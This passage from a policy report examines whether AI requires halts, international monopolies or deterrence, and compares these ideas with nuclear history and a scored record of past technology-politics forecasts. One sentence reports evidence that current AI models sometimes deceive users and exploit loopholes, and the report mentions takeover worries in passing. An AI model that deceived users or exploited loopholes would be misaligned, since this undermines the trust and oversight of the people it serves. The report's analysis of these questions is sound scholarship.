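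Secret training on a small cluster would be very slow, since 16 chips that each manage 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² operations would produce a model as able as one that now takes 10²⁴ operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only the chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, and have inspectors interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could disrupt it by other means.

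This is a requirement claim about survival, like the one in *One World or None*. Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable response to the danger that people lose control of AI. They argue that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence safe, that one failure anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is too high. There is good evidence that today's models sometimes deceive users and exploit loopholes, but the inference from those failures to human extinction is a forecast that nobody has been able to test. The treaty would need far less than a world government, though, because countries would go on governing everything else.

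Under an international monopoly, any advanced project outside the official one would be a violation, so inspectors would have less to find out. The Acheson-Lilienthal report made the same argument. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think a monopoly deserves another look for that reason, though countries might lose some sovereignty. They compare it with limits on the spread of the technology and with verified restrictions on its development. They found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They think it is too early to say which of these arrangements is most feasible, and they do not claim that AI requires a monopoly.

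In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a body that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks that such a body could take on: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training run, and confirming that developers' test results are genuine. The proposal for such an agency is a policy preference. Ho and colleagues say only that such institutions may have an important role, and they doubt that standards could keep up with the technology.

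In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level abilities before anyone else. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, companies still run the leading American efforts, but the date he predicted has not passed. The commission's argument depends on the goal of American supremacy, much as Seeley's depended on the goal of keeping Britain a first-rank power. It gives someone who doesn't share that goal no reason to think that AI requires the project.

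**Deterrence.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that such a project would provoke an attack. They say satellites would easily spot a huge computing site in the desert, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Its spies or hackers could quietly spoil the training. If that failed, China could attack the site's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists.

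Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack. To stop a rival's AI project, it has to act before the project is finished, when it can only guess how dangerous the project is. Suppose that domination by a rival would be 20 times as bad for a government as the retaliation it expects for sabotage. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the government thinks the project has more than a 5 percent chance of leading to that domination. A wrong estimate may lead it to let a dangerous project finish or to start a war over an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, agreed steps for escalation and building data centres far from cities.

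*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI without stopping it. If developers learned to keep hackers out, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades. Their prediction that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance is a tendency claim, and their advice on keeping the standoff stable is a policy preference.

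### How far AI resembles uranium and plutonium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Such comparisons are common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The table compares AI and nuclear technology on the points that matter most for control.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI |
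|---|---|---|
| Detectability | The materials are radioactive, and making them takes specialised plants | Satellites can see large data centres, but chips give off no radiation and outsiders cannot see what they are computing |
| Cost | Making material for a bomb is still difficult and expensive | The most advanced models cost a great deal to train, but matching an older model gets cheaper every year |
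| Copying | A thief gains only the material he takes | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, from fuel that is usually too weak for a bomb | Useful in almost every industry, often with the same chips and models that an army would use |
| Private ownership | Governments controlled the technology in its first decades | Companies build nearly all the leading models |

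Chips resemble uranium much more than models do. They are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could make the problem about as manageable as past nuclear inspections if they concentrated on chips. But even a perfect inventory of chips would not undo the publication of a trained model.

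Private ownership greatly affects who has to agree to international control. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Truman could offer to hand over America's bomb factories because the government owned them. A president who promised today's data centres to an international body would first have to buy or seize them, or persuade Congress to regulate their owners.

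Zaidi and Dafoe describe another difference between AI and nuclear weapons that affects deterrence. Once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so two governments may be less willing to freeze their positions.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point to most of these differences, and to the lack of any AI disaster as plain as Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings from plans that failed and makes it possible to discuss radical options. That is a fair reason to study the history. But the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it probably left out many people who think the comparison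 is a waste of time. The number of works it found is therefore not evidence that AI needs nuclear-style control.

The period from 1944 to 1951 offers some warnings. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical plans can win official support in a crisis, but that support may be shallow and brief. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the American plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the people who wrote it. Secrecy also worked badly. Within a week of Hiroshima, General Groves approved the publication of an official account of the bomb project, hoping to mark out what scientists could discuss, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

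Supporters of a national AI project could also underestimate China, as Groves underestimated the Soviet Union. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one unexpected event could have changed its outcome. In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than an agency with a narrow task. The later creation of the IAEA fits this view.

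### The spread of open-weight models

A monopoly cannot control models that other people already have. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and in August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively, several times the limit in their proposed treaty. The treaty would ban training more such models, but people could keep using the copies they have. One H100 chip can run gpt-oss-120B, and the treaty would let anyone own sixteen without inspection.

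By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best closed ones. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models hundreds of millions of times. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb has relied on Qwen for customer service software, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

This does not rule out control of future models, because training a better one still takes many chips. Developers can also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. But if a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, and open-weight developers match it some months later, governments have only those months to respond. By comparison, the IAEA was founded three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

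The spread of these models weakens the case for a single national project most. An American project would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their work, whereas a treaty that included China could. But the treaty would have to come before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be much more intrusive.

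### The case against central control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a powerful general technology like electricity or the internet, and that societies can govern it in similar ways. New methods may appear quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and people and institutions need longer to change how they work. This would leave regulators, courts and insurers time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that greater intelligence by itself would let a machine escape human control.

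More than a billion people now use AI, and it does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, so the forecast of slow change is harder to defend than it was in early 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that a hospital or a power station does not have to give a model control as soon as it becomes capable. That is a good reply to concerns about accidents in regulated industries, but a weaker one to concerns about criminals, who can use a model without a regulator's approval.

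For misuse, they recommend resilience, which means making attacks less harmful and recovery easier. A request for a model to write an email often doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can scan for signs of fraud. They think attempts to limit AI to a few developers could make society less resilient, because everyone would then depend on those developers and their safeguards.

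Scher and colleagues reply that defence may be too expensive or too slow. Each side is probably right about different dangers. A software company with early access to a powerful model could find and repair many faults before open-weight models caught up. Defending against biological threats is harder, because countermeasures can take months even when work is exceptionally fast. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first vaccines until that December. Governments can also act on particular dangers without controlling AI as a whole. Bostrom himself suggests closer oversight of companies that make DNA to order, and background checks for staff in some laboratories.

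Central control could also produce the tyranny that many of its supporters fear. Bostrom writes that if a bad ideology or a special interest captured a world authority, no rival state would remain to show that another way of governing worked better. A single AI project would give its leaders the exclusive access that could make a coup possible. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

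That comparison assumes that one developer gets far ahead and keeps control of what it builds. Several companies are now close together, with open-weight models not far behind, so there could instead be many capable developers. The treaty would also concentrate less power than a monopoly, since its council would prevent superintelligence rather than own it.

Someone may accept that a halt would make people safer from AI and still reasonably oppose it. Suppose a halt cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 4 percent but raised the chance of a lasting tyranny from 3 to 12 percent. A person who thought the two outcomes equally bad would reject the halt, because it would remove six points of risk and add nine, while a person who thought extinction twice as bad as tyranny would accept it. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about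 them.

### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of the plans for a halt or an international monopoly. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss it, but gave neither the power to inspect anything.

The United States and China went a little further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two sides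 agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence. They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

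These steps fit deterrence between rivals better than they fit a treaty or a monopoly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles. The new channel likewise lets two governments warn each other about an accident, but it does not limit the chips either can buy or the models either can train.

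## Whether competition between states enforces the order

Many arguments that a technology demands a political order rely on competition between states. In these arguments, a country may dislike the order, but rivals that adopt it will grow stronger and then defeat the country, absorb it or force it to copy them. Seeley reasoned this way when he warned that small states would become unsafe, and supporters of a single American AI project reason the same way. If the premise is right, competition can come close to forcing states to adopt an order that gives even a modest advantage.

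Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who studied the atomic plans of 1946 with Zaidi, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition limits how societies can organise themselves. He called this "military-economic adaptationism". He wanted to explain why scholars who study one invention closely tend to find people making choices, while those who compare whole centuries tend to find societies moving in the same direction. On his account, people can organise a workshop more or less as they like, but a way of life must compete with rivals for the resources it needs to survive and spread. Critics of determinism had said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe repeated his reply in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Competition can have this effect without any fighting, because governments also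 reform when they expect a war.

On this account, selection is reliable only if competition is strong, the arrangements differ greatly in performance, and the comparison covers a long period or a large area. The smaller the difference in performance, the longer selection takes. Suppose two states start out equally strong, and the strength of one relative to the other grows by a fraction *g* each year. If it can dictate to the other once it is *R* times as strong, it reaches that point after ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

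| Extra growth per year | Years to become twice as strong | Years to become eight times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 209 |
| 3% | 23 | 70 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

A country with an open land border might be in danger once a neighbour is twice as strong, while an island might be safe until a rival is eight times as strong. If an inefficient political order put the island at a small disadvantage, the island could keep that order for two centuries.

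### Japan before and after 1853

Japan did keep an unusual order for about that long. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese almost entirely stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637. He took this as proof that people can control technology. Dafoe similarly told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate, Japan's military government, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country forgot how.

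Japanese historians reject this story. Enomoto (2018), in an article also titled *Giving Up the Gun*, summarises their evidence. The weapons ordinance of 1588 mentioned firearms, but officials mostly used it to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked the warrior class. In 1641 villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns grew to 586 by 1836.

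Japan stopped improving its guns, however, and seldom fired them at people. Villagers used theirs mainly against boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks long after European armies had changed to flintlocks and then to percussion rifles. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so its rulers could fall behind without suffering for it. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, had already doubted that a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove Perrin's point. The corrected story still fits Dafoe's theory, because weak competition let Japan neglect a weapon, but it is poor evidence that a society can give one up.

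In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a combined Western fleet attacked Shimonoseki in 1864. Leaders from the two domains that had suffered these attacks helped overthrow the shogunate in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned samurai from wearing swords in 1876. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

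This is one of the clearest historical cases of selection by competition. A feudal order that had lasted for more than two centuries disappeared within about twenty years of meeting stronger rivals. But competition left the Japanese considerable choice about what to put in its place. The powers that threatened them included a republic, a parliamentary monarchy and an autocracy. Japan modelled its navy on Britain's, and its constitution of 1889 largely on Prussia's. Elected parties formed most of its governments in the 1920s, soldiers dominated them in the 1930s, and American occupiers imposed democracy after 1945. The occupiers chose democracy because they believed in it, not because Japanese factories needed it to work.

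Foreign pressure does not always lead to reform either. Britain defeated China in 1842, eleven years before Perry reached Japan, but the Qing dynasty failed to build a modern state comparable to Japan's. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) compares the two countries and argues that states differ in their ability to adopt what works elsewhere. China lost wars, ports and territory, yet no rival absorbed it, and the dynasty survived until 1912.

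Conquest has seldom eliminated whole states since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still motivates reform.

### What competition does to the spread of technology

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested part of the mechanism with data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how fast each country's use of each technology per person grew, counting, for example, kilometres of railway, telephones and tractors. They expected governments to promote new technology more when power was spread among many states, because each government would have more rivals to fear.

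Their measure of power combines population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s* is each state's share of the world's power and *n* is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Four states with equal power give a score of 0. If one of the four has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, the score is 0.6. The actual score has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

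When concentration fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a drop of one standard deviation, technology use grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, or about 31 percent faster. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

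This is good evidence of a connection, though weaker than the 80,000 observations make it look. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the study has fewer than 200 different values for the supposed cause. Other worldwide changes could have affected both concentration and adoption. The result still held when Milner and Solstad allowed for the Cold War and the five years after each world war.

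Sweden's example makes the mechanism more believable. Its parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. It soon approved large public investments, and the future finance minister, Johan August Gripenstedt, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on building railways.

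But Milner and Solstad studied only the adoption of physical equipment, which is different from adopting a political order. Sweden gave Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's engineering corps, near-dictatorial powers to plan and build its main railway lines, but it did not govern the rest of the country that way. In 1866 it replaced its four estates of nobles, clergy, townsmen and farmers with an elected parliament of two chambers, and it later became a full democracy.

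The same study found that countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic. A rise of ten points on the polity2 index was associated with roughly one percentage point more growth in technology use each year. Prosperity may have encouraged both changes. But if democracy does speed adoption, competition to adopt new machines should favour democracy.

### Wells on war and socialism

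In *What Is Coming?* (1916), H. G. Wells wrote that the First World War would probably leave Europe with more highly organised and more socialist states. In his view, a government that let private owners run its railways and factories for profit would lose to one that organised them for war.

The fighting countries did adopt similar controls within about three years, despite their different political systems. Britain, a parliamentary monarchy, took charge of its railways in August 1914 and of all its coal mines by early 1917. The United States, a republic, ran its railways from the end of 1917. Germany, a semi-authoritarian empire whose army had great political power, made men between 17 and 60 liable for war work in December 1916.

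Most of the controls ended once the danger passed. The United States returned its railways to their owners in March 1920, and Britain gave back its mines and railways in 1921. Russia was the main exception, but the Bolsheviks had wanted to nationalise industry anyway. Britain and the United States also gave up most of their wartime controls after 1945.

The two world wars left governments permanently larger. British public spending was about an eighth of national income in 1913, half in 1918 and around a quarter through the 1920s. In the United States, the number of people paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and the tax on ordinary wages remained after the war.

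Wells was therefore right about how industrial countries fight and about the bigger governments they would have after the war, but he was wrong to expect socialism to follow in most of them. Competition enforced central control only while that competition was intense, as one would expect from Dafoe's conditions.

### Whether one order fights better

War selects a political order only if states with other orders keep losing. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that since the early nineteenth century democracies had won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships. They argued that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative.

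If caution explains the figure, the figure does not show that democracies are stronger. A weak country that attacked only weaker ones would also have an excellent record. In 2009 the political scientist Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, counting draws and treating countries that joined a war later as a separate group. The democracies' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

Wealth seems to matter more. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) cites Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. The historian Azar Gat has argued that the democracies won the great wars of the twentieth century largely because the United States was so big. He thinks Germany and Japan lost because they were too small, not because dictatorship was inefficient.

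Gat's argument and the opposite argument both rest on very few wars. The evidence gives no good reason to think that democracies fight worse than autocracies. Someone who expects competition to eliminate democracy has to show that AI will change this.

### The rivalry over AI

The United States and China compete intensely for markets, allies and military advantage, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national security. But both have nuclear weapons, so neither can try to conquer the other without risking its own cities. The threat of conquest that ended Japan's feudal order is therefore largely missing. The gap in AI performance is also small so far, a matter of months, whereas Japan's matchlocks were centuries behind Perry's cannon. Each country has built an advanced AI industry under its own political order.

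A lasting gap in growth could matter more. China's economy grew about seven percentage points a year faster than America's for three decades after 1980, and the United States did not adopt one-party rule. But China had started out very poor and was still catching up. If AI gave one of today's two largest economies an extra 10 percentage points of growth a year, within seven years it would be twice the size of a rival that started out equal. Competition might also select a political order quickly if AI let one state disable the other's nuclear forces. Even then, the winner's order would prevail because that country had developed the technology first, which would not prove that AI requires that order.

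Ding and Dafoe give reasons to expect slower military effects. They compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and depends on related inventions. Electricity's main military uses were searchlights, radio, telephones, the control of guns and the greater output of electrified factories, not the destructive rays that writers in the 1890s expected. These uses took decades to spread. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

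Countries with strong civilian electrical industries gained most. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to Russian orders sent by radio. Russia's submarines, which did not need such a broad industrial base, compared much better with Britain's. Poor generalship also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg, and Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. Still, the comparison with submarines makes the industrial explanation fairly convincing. That explanation does not favour one political order, since parliamentary Britain and imperial Germany both had strong electrical industries.

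Ding and Dafoe think AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s. They also warn against confusing fast technical progress with fast adoption. AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote in 2023, and it now does part of the research that improves it. That should shorten the delay, but by how much depends on what causes the delay. Suppose that 26 years remained in 2026, half for inventing and testing systems and half for retraining and reorganising armed forces. If AI made the first half go five times as fast, the total would fall to about 16 years. It could never fall below 13 years unless the second half also became shorter.

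War can also shorten the second half. Ukraine and Russia made small drones central to their fighting within about three years of the 2022 invasion, far faster than the American navy adopted radio in peacetime. AI systems may also require less reorganisation than electricity did, because they run on computers that armed forces already own and can take over some staff work. Ding and Dafoe's date therefore looks too late for many uses, although procurement, training and officers' reluctance to give up authority will still slow others.

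Competition between states will put the most strain on the reluctance to take humans out of military decisions. If an army that let AI choose its targets without human approval could act much faster, its rivals would feel pressure to do the same. The November 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military decisions works against that pressure, but either government may abandon it if it suspects the other of cheating.

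## How often the claims came true

Twenty of the claims are definite enough to compare with what happened. The table omits theories about the past, such as Wittfogel's on irrigation, and forecasts that can't be judged for another century or so, such as Wendt's forecast of a world state. "Partly" in the sixth column means that the predicted political order appeared in some countries or for a limited time, whether or not the technology caused it.

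| Author and date | Technology | Order predicted | Kind of claim | Did the technical premise hold? | Did the order appear? | What else survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, 1794 | Printing | The end of despotism | Requirement | Yes | Partly | Dictatorships |
| Dalhousie, 1853 | Railways | Firmer imperial rule in India | Possibility | Yes | Yes, until 1947 | Self-governing countries with railways |
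| Marx, 1853 | Railways | An industrial India without caste | Requirement | Partly | No | Caste |
| Seeley, 1883 | Steamships and telegraphs | A federal Greater Britain | Close to requirement | Partly | No | Small independent states |
| Wells, 1901 | Fast transport | Regional unions | Tendency | Yes | Partly | Separate nation states |
| Mackinder, 1904 | Transcontinental railways | A dominant Eurasian empire | Tendency | No | No | Sea powers |
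| Wells, 1916 | Industrial warfare | Socialist states | Tendency | Yes | Partly | Market economies |
| Lenin, 1918–20 | Machine industry and electricity | Central command of the economy | Requirement | Partly | Partly | Market economies |
| Scott, 1932 | Labour-saving machinery | Rule by engineers | Requirement | No | No | Prices, wages and elected governments |
| Russell, 1936 | Bombers | World government | Requirement | No | No | Sovereign states |
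| Burnham, 1941 | Large industry | Managerial super-states | Requirement | Yes | No | Democracies with private ownership |
| Orwell, 1945 | Atomic bombs | A few despotic super-states | Tendency | Yes | Partly | Democracies and small states |
| Einstein, 1945–47 | Atomic bombs | World government | Requirement | Yes | No | Sovereign states |
| Burnham, 1947 | Atomic bombs | An American or communist world empire | Requirement | Yes | No | Sovereign states |
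| Kerr and colleagues, 1960 | Modern industry | Mixed economies with shared power | Tendency | Yes | Partly | One-party rule in China |
| Lange, 1967 | Computers | Central planning | Possibility | Partly | No | Markets |
| Ayres, 1975 | Plutonium fuel | Heavy surveillance of the public | Tendency | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hayes, 1977 | Nuclear power | Authoritarian government | Requirement | Yes | No | Democracies such as France |
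| Reagan, 1989 | Microchips | The end of totalitarian rule | Tendency | Partly | Partly | Communist rule in China |
| Clinton, 2000 | The internet | A freer China | Tendency | Partly | No | Communist rule in China |

Some entries are judgement calls. Orwell's forecast is rated "partly" because two nuclear super-states dominated the world for forty years, but only one was a dictatorship.

### Which claims did best

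None of the ten requirement claims, including Seeley's, came true. A requirement claim comes true only if the order it predicts appears and the alternatives fail, and in every case some alternative survived. Because that test is hard to pass, a fairer one for all the claims is whether the predicted order appeared at least in part. It did for two of the ten requirement claims and for five of the seven tendency claims that events have tested. One of those two requirement claims was Lenin's, which hardly counts as a forecast because he was in a position to impose the order himself.

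The tendency claims look more accurate here than they were, because the predicted order sometimes appeared mainly for other reasons, as in eastern Europe in 1989. Few of these claims have been tested by comparing places, as Bentzen and colleagues did for irrigation.

Only two of the claims were about what a technology would make possible, which is too few for a comparison. Dalhousie was right that trains could concentrate troops, but he would have been right even if the British had never needed to do it. No country has run its whole economy by computer, so Lange's claim remains open.

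The writers were right about technology more often than about politics. The technical premise held fully in ten of the twenty cases and failed outright in only three. Five of the requirement claims had a sound technical premise, but the predicted order appeared in only one of those cases, Condorcet's, and only in some countries. The error in most of the requirement claims was therefore the inference from the technology to a form of government.

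Forecasts of scale and danger did better than forecasts of institutions, but they were still unreliable, and four of the nine failed. Seeley was roughly right about the size of the future great powers, Wells about naval leadership, and Clinton about the growth of the Chinese internet. The atomic scientists correctly predicted that there would be no defence against the bomb and that it would not stay secret for long. The failed forecasts were Mackinder's Asian railways, the knock-out blow from the air, C. P. Snow's atomic explosions within ten years and the 2,000 American reactors.

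The dangers described in the essays of *One World or None* came about more fully than the political remedies they proposed. In its 2007 introduction, the Federation of American Scientists credits Louis Ridenour with predicting cruise missiles and the great difficulty of missile defence. Harold Urey foresaw the fear and secrecy that the bomb would cause among nations. But the UN still lacks the ready-to-deploy army that Einstein suggested, and the introduction calls Leo Szilard's plan for an international body of scientists to monitor arms naive in hindsight. The Federation published the original book, so it is not a neutral judge, and Einstein's and Szilard's proposals were not quite forecasts.

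Even a correct forecast about the scale of future powers may owe little to a theory about technology. Deudney points out that Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that America and Russia seemed destined to sway half the globe, and that the economist Friedrich List predicted in 1846 that the United States would overtake Britain. Russia had no public railway when Tocqueville wrote. Seeley could have made his best forecast from a map and population figures, without considering steam.

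Writers also cited the same technology to demand opposite political orders. Steam and electricity led Seeley to propose a voluntary federation of British settlers. In Germany, according to Deudney, similar thinking encouraged a widespread belief that the country had to expand aggressively to survive. The bomb led Einstein to call for an elected world assembly and Burnham to call for an American empire. Lange thought computers suited planners, while Reagan thought they would destroy the governments that did the planning. If two writers say that a technology requires incompatible orders, at least one must be wrong, whatever happens later.

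### What distorts the count

Failed claims that became famous are easier to find than successful ones that drew little notice. Burnham is in the table twice partly because Orwell listed his mistakes, including his description of Germany's conquest of Europe as "irreversible". Hardly anyone remembers the officials who argued early in the twentieth century that radio stations would interfere with one another unless governments assigned the frequencies, as nearly every country now does. Their claim is not in the table because it concerned a single institution rather than a whole political order, but its success suggests that narrow requirement claims come true more often than broad ones.

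The table also leaves out a prediction that would have succeeded in Japan. Someone who said in 1850 that the country's feudal order could not survive contact with industrial powers would have looked wrong until 1853, but right by 1876. That person would only have had to predict which order would fail, however. Most of the writers in the table also predicted what would replace the old order, which is much harder.

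Vague claims distort the count in the opposite direction, because they are hard to mark as failures. Condorcet set no date for the end of despotism, so his admirers can count every new democracy as progress and every dictatorship as a delay. Undated claims that a technology requires a particular political order may also still come true. This report counts Einstein's as a failure only because it has not come true in eighty years.

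Forecasts can also change the outcome. The warnings about plutonium made the fuel slightly harder to justify, and fear of the bomb helped produce the inspections and treaties that made a world government seem less necessary. A warning that helps prevent what it predicts looks like a false alarm. The German belief in expansion had the opposite effect, because a government that thinks it must conquer its neighbours may start the war it expects.

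### A base rate and its limits

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. With few cases, the plain share can mislead. None of the ten requirement claims succeeded, but it would be rash to conclude that the next one has no chance at all. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple correction. If *k* of *n* past cases succeeded, the estimate for the next is

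(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The formula follows from assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives 50 percent when there are no cases, and the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

How often the claims came true depends on which claims are included and how success is defined. At least two selections are reasonable. One includes only the ten requirement claims, because they are the boldest. The other includes all nineteen claims that events have tested, which leaves out only Ayres's.

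| Cases | The order appeared and the alternatives failed | The order appeared at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Ten requirement claims | 0 of 10, so 1/12 = 8% | 2 of 10, so 3/12 = 25% |
| All nineteen tested claims | 0 of 19, so 1/21 = 5% | 8 of 19, so 9/21 = 43% |

The estimates range from 5 to 43 percent, and there is no way to tell from the history which is correct. A few missing cases could also change them substantially. If a historian found three forgotten requirement claims that had fully succeeded, the 8 percent estimate would rise to 4/15, or 27 percent.

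None of these figures is the probability that a claim about AI will come true. Laplace's rule treats each case as an independent draw from the same source, but three of the nineteen claims concern the atomic bomb and two come from Burnham. The rule also ignores everything specific to the new case. The clearest problem is that people make incompatible claims about AI. If one writer predicts universal dictatorship, another a democratic world government and a third a world of independent democracies, the rule gives each prediction a 43 percent chance. These add up to 129 percent, even though at most one of the predictions can come true.

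The same problem affects careful research. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) studied how often countries openly become nuclear powers. They listed 21 plausible candidates in 1988 and again in 1997. By 2022, 5 of the 42 entries, or 12 percent, had become nuclear powers, with Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because they were on both lists. If the lists had included all of the roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been between 1 and 2 percent. Both figures are accurate, but the first is more useful for judging Iran and the second for a country picked at random.

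### What research on long-range forecasting found

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts that specialists had made about politics and economics, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better in their own fields than experts from other fields did, or to beat simple base rates on matters such as changes of leader. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues object to the popular summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which is not what the study found.

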